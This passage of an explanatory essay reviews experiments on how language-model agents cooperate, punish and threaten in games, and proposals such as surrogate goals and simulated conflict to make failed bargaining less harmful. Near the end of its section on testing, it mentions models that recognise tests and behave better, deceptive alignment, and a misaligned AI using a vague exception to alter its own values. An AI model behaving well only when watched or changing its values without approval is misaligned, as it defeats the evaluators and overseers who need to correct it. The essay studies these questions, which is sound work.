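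The tournaments also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance was 75%, defectors thrived, as we would expect when a match will probably end before anyone can retaliate. Gemini's harshness therefore suited that tournament better than OpenAI's generosity.

Some models don't seem to look ahead in this way. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in the public goods game that students played in sixteen cities. Without punishment, people gradually contributed less during the game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't take the chance to defect safely when told they were in the last round. The newer models that Chupilkin tested reacted to a known end by going to war in every game. Greater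 foresight might therefore make models less cooperative when they know a relationship is about to end.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports older evidence that one early OpenAI model bargained much like people in the ultimatum game. It almost always accepted offers of half the money or more and almost always rejected offers of a tenth or less. The paper also reports that GPT-4 did particularly well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but worse in the game about two friends who prefer different concerts, which is closer to a dispute over fairness.

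The rules of a game can also make models look more hostile than they are. In the board game Diplomacy, players can gain only at each other's expense, so the game rewards deception and betrayal. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) instead lets players either invest in armies or improve their own nations' welfare, and players in this version seized less territory from each other. The paper measures how much welfare several models, including GPT-4, achieved and how easily a hostile player could exploit them. Both measures matter because a model could seem peaceful just by letting others take whatever they want.

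### Do models punish more than people do?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. A reward cost one token and gave the other agent one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from the other agent. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

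| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments for each reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning setting) | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. GPT-4o earned the most of any model and punished almost nobody. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to contribute less, and most o1-mini and o1-preview agents were free riders.

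The result for o3-mini is more worrying. On its high reasoning setting, it contributed a fair amount but earned only 37 tokens, fewer than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Punishment was presumably the reason, since contributions add to the group's total and rewards only move tokens between agents.

In another experiment, models look much harsher than people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,017 people in a game where one player divides 30 points between itself and somebody else. An observer with 10 points can then spend up to 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The players never meet again, so the observer gains nothing by punishing.

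All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became less fair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the division was slightly unequal, at 16 points to 14, and then stayed high. The cost of punishment also had less effect on the models than on people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher.

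Taking all 16 points from somebody who kept one more than a fair share is clearly disproportionate, so this is one of the more direct measurements of punitiveness. But the observer could only take everything or let the unfairness pass. The experiment therefore shows that these models would accept an excessive punishment when the alternative was none, but not that they would have chosen it over a small fine.

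Asking the models to report their emotions before deciding also made them punish more. The same was true of people, but the effect was larger in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' choices. Alternatively, a model that has just written a strongly negative reaction may tend to make choices that match it. In either case, a routine question about feelings could make a model harsher.

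o3-mini was milder than people in the experiment where it could reward as well as punish, and harsher than people in the one where it could only punish or do nothing.

### Norms that develop over generations

Models may also learn from earlier models how to treat wrongdoers. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with societies of 12 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but donors can see how their partner behaved in its last encounter. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

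Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o societies became slightly poorer in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash societies showed little lasting improvement. Small differences at the start may have had large effects. On average, the first generation of Claude agents gave away 44% and 47% of its resources in the two runs where cooperation failed to develop, and between 50% and 54% in the three where it succeeded. With only five runs, though, this could be a coincidence.

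Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish a partner by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Gemini used this option in 14.29% of encounters, and its societies became much poorer. GPT-4o used it in 1.65%, and its societies changed little. Claude used it in only 0.06%, but its societies did better than they had without the option. Punishment this rare can hardly have caused the improvement directly. Perhaps the possibility of punishment encouraged Claude's agents to give more, or perhaps these runs happened to start well.

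Survival depended on rank, but Gemini's agents probably gained no advantage from punishing each other, because each punishment hurt only one of an agent's 11 rivals.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) found the opposite problem. Its agents chose between cheap and expensive meals, apparently at the group's expense. The researchers assigned them strategies for punishing defectors, who ordered the expensive meals, and the agents reliably punished the right agents. But when the model decided how severe the punishment should be, defectors took over by the second iteration, probably because the penalties were too weak to deter them.

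### Have researchers measured spite?

None of these experiments isolates spite. Payne's models made many threats, but they were competing for territory, and threats could help them gain or keep it. Gemini's punishments in the donation game could have been spiteful if its partners were generous, or a clumsy attempt at justice if they were stingy. To measure vengefulness, researchers would need to compare how a model treats somebody who has wronged it with how it treats somebody who hasn't, when revenge brings no advantage. Liu and colleagues come close, but their models were observers rather than victims.

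Asking models directly about their motives may not help much. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models to simulate people's ratings of four motives, compared these with real people's ratings, and found that models tend to understate malice. A model that does this might also describe its own spiteful action as fair, and a questionnaire would then miss the spite.

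### What a better test would need

The tests matter mainly for what we can learn from them about more powerful systems in a real conflict. Taylor accepts that nobody can simulate such a conflict faithfully enough to check whether a measurement predicts how a system would behave in it. She suggests checking whether the measurement at least predicts behaviour in other situations that researchers can observe. Researchers should also compare different tests of the same property, make small changes to the wording, and look for cases where a test gives the wrong answer.

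Current tests often fail a basic check, because models give different answers when asked the same question again. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about crises. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear options unusually often, but 78% of those choices came on questions where it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. Its high score therefore reflects inconsistency at least as much as a settled preference. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat at random could still cause a war.

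Inconsistent answers are less of a problem if the model writes down a complete strategy in advance. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) tests strategies that models wrote this way for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy is turned into a program that plays matches of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move has a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. Anyone can read the program to see how it responds to a mistake. But a model might not follow its own plan when it decides one move at a time.

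A test can also give misleading results if it leaves out the answer a model would have chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.7 refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Conditional commitments are one of the more promising ways to avoid conflict, so a test that offers only "yes" and "no" may make a model that would negotiate sensibly look hostile.

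Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the bravado came from the assigned role. In the games about a rising power, the models always reasoned that they had to act before the balance of power shifted. This is the logic Fearon and Powell describe. But the instructions had told the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, so we can't tell whether the models would have reasoned this way without that instruction.

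Models also often detect that nothing is at stake. Several of them, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that launches in a game might also launch in reality, or it may only be playing to win. The points that models give up to punish each other also have no real value to them, which could explain why losing points did so little to deter the models in *Outraged AI* from punishing. If so, a model that controlled real resources might be more careful with them.

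The error could also go the other way, because a model that realises its developers are testing it may behave better than it otherwise would. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests. Taylor mentions that anyone measuring advanced systems will have to deal with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide its real goals.

Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy than the overall rates. From Chupilkin's study, we can reasonably conclude that these models fought less when they could talk, since everything else stayed the same, but not that AI systems go to war 65% of the time. Another group would have to find the same effect in different games and with different models before anyone should expect it to hold for future systems.

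Taylor warns that training models directly on tests like these would make the tests much less useful as measurements. A model trained to give mild answers to questions about punishment might have become less punitive, or it might only have learned to recognise such questions.

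## Can agents agree in advance to make failed bargaining less harmful?

Most of the remedies so far are meant to prevent bargaining from failing. Agents could also accept that it will sometimes fail and agree beforehand on a less harmful way to fail. In the dispute over 100, A and B would make the same demands as before, but they would lose less if those demands clashed.

The two main proposals are surrogate goals, which deal with threats, and simulated conflict, which deals with wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

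### Surrogate goals

Suppose again that A threatens to create minds in pain unless B hands over 20. B considers this harm as bad as losing 45, and carrying out the threat would cost A 5 in computing power. B can deflect the threat in four steps:

1. B picks something that would cost A just as much but hurt nobody, such as A wasting 5 units of its own resources.
2. B hands its bargaining over to an AI agent that minds this waste exactly as much as it minds the suffering, so that it gives in to either threat equally often.
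3. B proves to A that the agent really has this goal.
4. A threatens to waste the resources. If the agent refuses and A carries out the threat, A loses 5 and nobody suffers.

If the agent gives in half the time, A still gains 7.5 on average from each threat. B's average loss falls from 32.5 to 10, because it still gives up 20 half the time but never suffers the harm.

A therefore has no reason to resist the change, and B doesn't have to judge how strong its own position is. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with paying A a fixed sum to leave B alone, which would require B to guess how much A could have extracted.

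A is now indifferent between threatening the waste and threatening the suffering. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate threat require slightly fewer of A's resources, so that A prefers it. For example, the agent might give in to a threat to waste 4.9 units as often as to a threat of suffering that would take A 5 units to carry out. A larger difference could make up for A's doubts about whether the agent really minds the waste.

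The comparison should include everything A would lose by creating suffering. If A would also lose allies worth 10, the waste should come to about 15. If A would lose much less through the substitute, it could be tempted to make threats it otherwise wouldn't.

### Simulated conflict

Now suppose A and B have each committed to demanding 69. They would normally fight, which is worth 30 to each. Instead, they could agree beforehand that if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and give the winner the whole resource. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but nobody destroys anything, so a clash is now worth 50 to each. Both still demand 69, so neither gives up any bargaining power.

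*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a version with a lottery, in which A has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. This is simpler if both sides agree on the odds. A simulation could settle a disagreement, but both sides would have to trust it, and it mustn't be so detailed that it contains soldiers who can suffer.

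As with the coin toss for a holy site, something must also bind the loser to the result.

The fallback doesn't have to be peaceful. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of an AI that will succeed them. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree that if their demands clash, each will still try to seize control, but without a doomsday device. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedents of single combat and "counting coup", in which warriors of the American Great Plains could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

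### What "safe" means

Both proposals are examples of *safe Pareto improvements*, or SPIs. Let p stand for the pair of policies that A and B would otherwise have followed, and let u(p) be what an agent gets as a result. An SPI is a change f to these policies such that, for both agents,

u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every p under consideration.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors also require that at least one agent does strictly better for at least one p. Simulated war meets this definition. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, nothing changes, and if they add up to more, each side gets 50 on average instead of 30.

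Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" (SPI) in 2022 with a slightly narrower definition. In their set-up, the players send representatives without knowing how these will play, but can instruct them to play a different game. The new game is an SPI if it leaves every player at least as well off as the original game would, however the representatives play, as long as their play meets certain assumptions.

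Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, make essentially the same two assumptions. First, players ignore any option that is worse than another of their options no matter what the other side does. Second, they play two games the same way if relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs would turn one game into the other.

"Safe" therefore means nobody has to estimate how the bargaining will go or agree on what would be fair. It doesn't mean outsiders benefit, or that the change is the best one available. Oesterheld has called this last point a gap in the justification for SPIs. Even if a change is certain to beat the default, an agent might prefer a third option to both.

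### A version for people and governments

Surrogate goals work only if A can tell what B's agent cares about, which is hard if that agent is a human negotiator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that others can check just by watching what happens.

In one example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, they fight. Before doing either, they agree to each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers at the same time, and let the result determine what they do.

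| What the countries write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One writes "navy" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

(The paper's own table has −5.5 in the last row, but −4 is the figure that fits its rule.)

The gains come from options that neither country would use by default. Controlling the whole seaway, including the other country's part, is worth 8 to the country that controls it and −1 to the other. If only one country writes "navy", they draw lots for the whole seaway, and the country that wrote it has a two-thirds chance of winning. That country gets 2/3 × 8 − 1/3 × 1 = 5 on average, and the other gets 2.

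Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the game has the same structure, and each country has as much reason to write "navy" as it had to send one. Writing "navy" must therefore still be dangerous. One way to reach the payoff of −4 is to toss a coin between joint control and a real war, which would halve the chance of war after a clash.

### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes both sides better off if their demands stay the same, but a softer landing can encourage them to demand more.

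Suppose the only agreement A and B can make is to fight without their worst weapons, which would raise the value of war to each from 30 to 40. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will demand 30 and a 60% chance that it will demand 50. Without the agreement, demanding 70 is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 to A, so A demands 50. With the agreement, demanding 70 is worth 52, so A demands 70. If B demands 50, it gets 50 without the agreement, but with the agreement it has to fight and gets 40. B should therefore agree only if it can be sure that A won't raise its demand.

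A may also worry about agents that don't take part. They might see A's interest in limiting conflict as weakness and demand more from it.

Finally, the two sides may disagree about which SPI to use. After a clash, any split that gives A between 30 and 70 is better for both than war, so choosing a split brings back the original dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues address all three problems with programs that can read each other's code. Each program checks whether the other will renegotiate, and if it won't, makes its ordinary demand. If both will, they work out what their ordinary demands would lead to. If the result would be wasteful, each lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose an outcome that is on both lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the original result stands.

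Their main theorem guarantees that each agent gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. Each agent therefore does no worse than if it had conceded everything.

In their example, two people, A and B, are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth 0 to both. If each insists on their favourite slot, they don't meet. With renegotiation, they can fall back on slot 3. A can safely offer this because B gets 1 from slot 3, the same as B would have got by accepting slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward B for holding out.

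The theorem guarantees nothing new in the dispute over 100. Conceding everything would leave A with 0, which is worse than the 30 it expects from war. But if war were worth −900 to each, the theorem would guarantee them at least 0. It rules out only outcomes that are worse for an agent than conceding everything. For s-risks, these may well be the most important outcomes to rule out, as long as the agents mind the suffering.

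The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents are assumed to know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly, and commit independently. They are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding to their list outcomes that don't reward the other side for holding out. They renegotiate whenever they expect to do equally well either way, and they share a rule for choosing between outcomes that both accept.

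DiGiovanni warns that an agent might decide how hard to bargain based on something as crude as whether its opponent uses SPIs. An agent must also be able to verify what the other would have demanded under different circumstances, and few real agents could prove that. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem if B hands all its bargaining to the new agent, because A would then only have to verify the change of goal. DiGiovanni also says one of the paper's programs needs fixing because it offers a fallback too freely and so invites exploitation. His unpublished work suggests that the agents may not need to commit independently, but he hasn't fully checked this.

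### Keeping demands the same

DiGiovanni distinguishes two senses in which A's demand can stay the same. Under *participation independence*, A makes the same demand as it would have if B hadn't taken part in the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, A makes the same demand as it would have if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part.

Suppose A expects B to agree to simulated war and so demands 60. A would make this demand even if B turned out not to take part, so A satisfies participation independence. But if A had known from the start that B wouldn't take part, it would have demanded only 50, so it violates foreknowledge independence. If B demands 50 and refuses to simulate, they fight a real war that they would have avoided if nobody had ever thought of simulating one.

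The argument for participation independence is that B can't lose bargaining power by taking part if A's demand doesn't depend on whether B takes part. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though he notes that this condition keeps an SPI from causing extra conflicts with agents that don't use one.

The difference affects when B should adopt a surrogate goal. If B first decides how to respond to threats, knowing that they will soon be harmless, it will be tempted to refuse more often. A would then have no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. If B adopts the surrogate goal first, it will really mind the waste when it decides how to respond, so it won't be tempted to refuse more often.

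### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

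The researchers measured how often each model gave in to the original threat, then tried to make it give in to the surrogate threat equally often. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responded to the originals.
- **Three-step prompting** asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it translate that threat into an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the translation.
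- **Three-step prompting with a trained translator** fine-tunes the model for the translation step.

The three-step methods run each step in a separate conversation, so the model isn't told that the threat it is responding to is a surrogate. If it were told, it might refuse to give in because nobody would get hurt, and the threatener would then lose interest in the surrogate.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and three-step prompting came a close second. Simple prompting did much worse.

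The researchers also tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Three-step prompting changed the models' decisions least, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned first and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

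Simple prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because it refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, the results favour three-step prompting, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These models are now old, and more capable ones may find the task easier. The experiments had no real threatener, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The models could also only give in or refuse. If the restaurant owner could instead answer the rumours with advertising, it isn't obvious what the matching response to burning money would be.

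### How often is a safe improvement available?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options for each player, and looked for several kinds of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). One kind, the *token game*, is an agreement like the one with pieces of paper. Another kind, which gives representatives new goals, is the closest to surrogate goals.

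| Method | Games with an SPI | Only one player can gain | Both gain and prefer the same SPI | Both gain but prefer different SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, players can burn money | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, players can pay each other | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

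Payments make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) about five times as common in token games, but in most of the games that have an SPI, only one player can gain. The other loses nothing but has no reason of its own to take part. Payments also give the players more to disagree about. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the percentages.

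The same paper describes how A and B could involve an outsider in the dispute over 100. Before they bargain, they sell a contract and promise that if their demands clash, they will divide the resource peacefully, keep only 30 each, and give the remaining 40 to the contract's holder. A buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a clash should be willing to pay up to 4 for the contract, which would give A and B 2 each whether or not they clash. This arrangement prevents the war without giving them a new reason to raise their demands, because they still lose as much from a clash as they would from a war.

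Such an SPI exists in almost any game where some possible outcome wastes something, if a buyer will pay for the contract. The buyer would profit from a clash, so it must be unable to influence the bargaining. A and B also must not commit to their demands before the sale or learn anything about each other from the price.

Finding an SPI can be hard even when one exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved in 2025 that deciding whether agents can achieve one by promising not to use certain options, such as particular weapons, is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large game. Even checking whether a particular set of promises works is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Giving up a weapon isn't always safe, because it may change who backs down.

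Token games are easier: if their outcomes can include lotteries, a computer can decide fairly quickly whether an SPI exists, and the 2026 paper shows that this remains true with payments or money burning. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and the researchers analysed all their random games on a laptop in about 17 hours. In practice, writing down the options and payoffs of a real dispute may be harder than the computation.

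Agents' ability to prove things to each other may matter more than their computing power. If all of them can credibly reveal what they would have done and commit to acting on it, an SPI exists whenever some plausible outcome of the game is wasteful. Simulated war relies on this ability because A and B need to know that their demands would have led to a fight.

### How agents could lose the option

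DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. An AI might hastily make a commitment that rules them out. For example, if it has committed to answering any clash with a real war, it can't later agree to a simulated one. An AI might also leave the option open but remove the other side's reason to accept it, for example by fixing its responses to threats before it adopts a surrogate goal.

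Safety rules that look sensible could have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human. He thinks this would add very little risk, but the exception would have to be narrow, because a misaligned AI could use a vague one to excuse other changes to its values.

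So far, the evidence on how well current models reason about SPIs is mostly anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that models are mostly poor at it, even with plenty of background material, although they can help with some tasks. Oesterheld and colleagues found a more basic problem in preliminary tests. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to.

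In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans more systematic tests of whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, misunderstand what an SPI is, or are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. DiGiovanni thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from today's.

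### What SPIs don't fix

A surrogate goal works best on a threatener that doesn't care whether anybody suffers. Suppose A would lose 5 by carrying out the original threat, but enjoys cruelty and values B's suffering at 2. A's net loss is then 3, so B has to offer a surrogate threat that A can carry out at a loss of less than 3. If A values the suffering at 8, it gains 3 by carrying out the original threat, and no surrogate that involves a loss for A will work.

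Simulated war has a similar limit. Like a coin toss for the whole resource, it offers nothing to very spiteful agents.

The threatener, A, can also threaten what B really cares about instead of the surrogate. B could discourage this by giving in to the original threat slightly less often, say 45% of the time instead of 50%, which works if A notices the difference and switches to the surrogate. But if A is too incompetent to notice, it carries out the original threat more often than before, and the average harm to B rises from 22.5 to 24.75.

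Other threateners may understand the surrogate goal but not believe in it, or may have committed to their threat before they heard of it. If B responds to threats against the surrogate goal in the same way as threats against its original goals, these threateners leave B as well off as it would be without the surrogate. Simulated war has no effect unless both sides take part.

Even a successful agreement protects only what the parties care about. If neither A nor B minds the suffering of its digital workers, avoiding a war leaves them with 40 more units of resources for running such workers.
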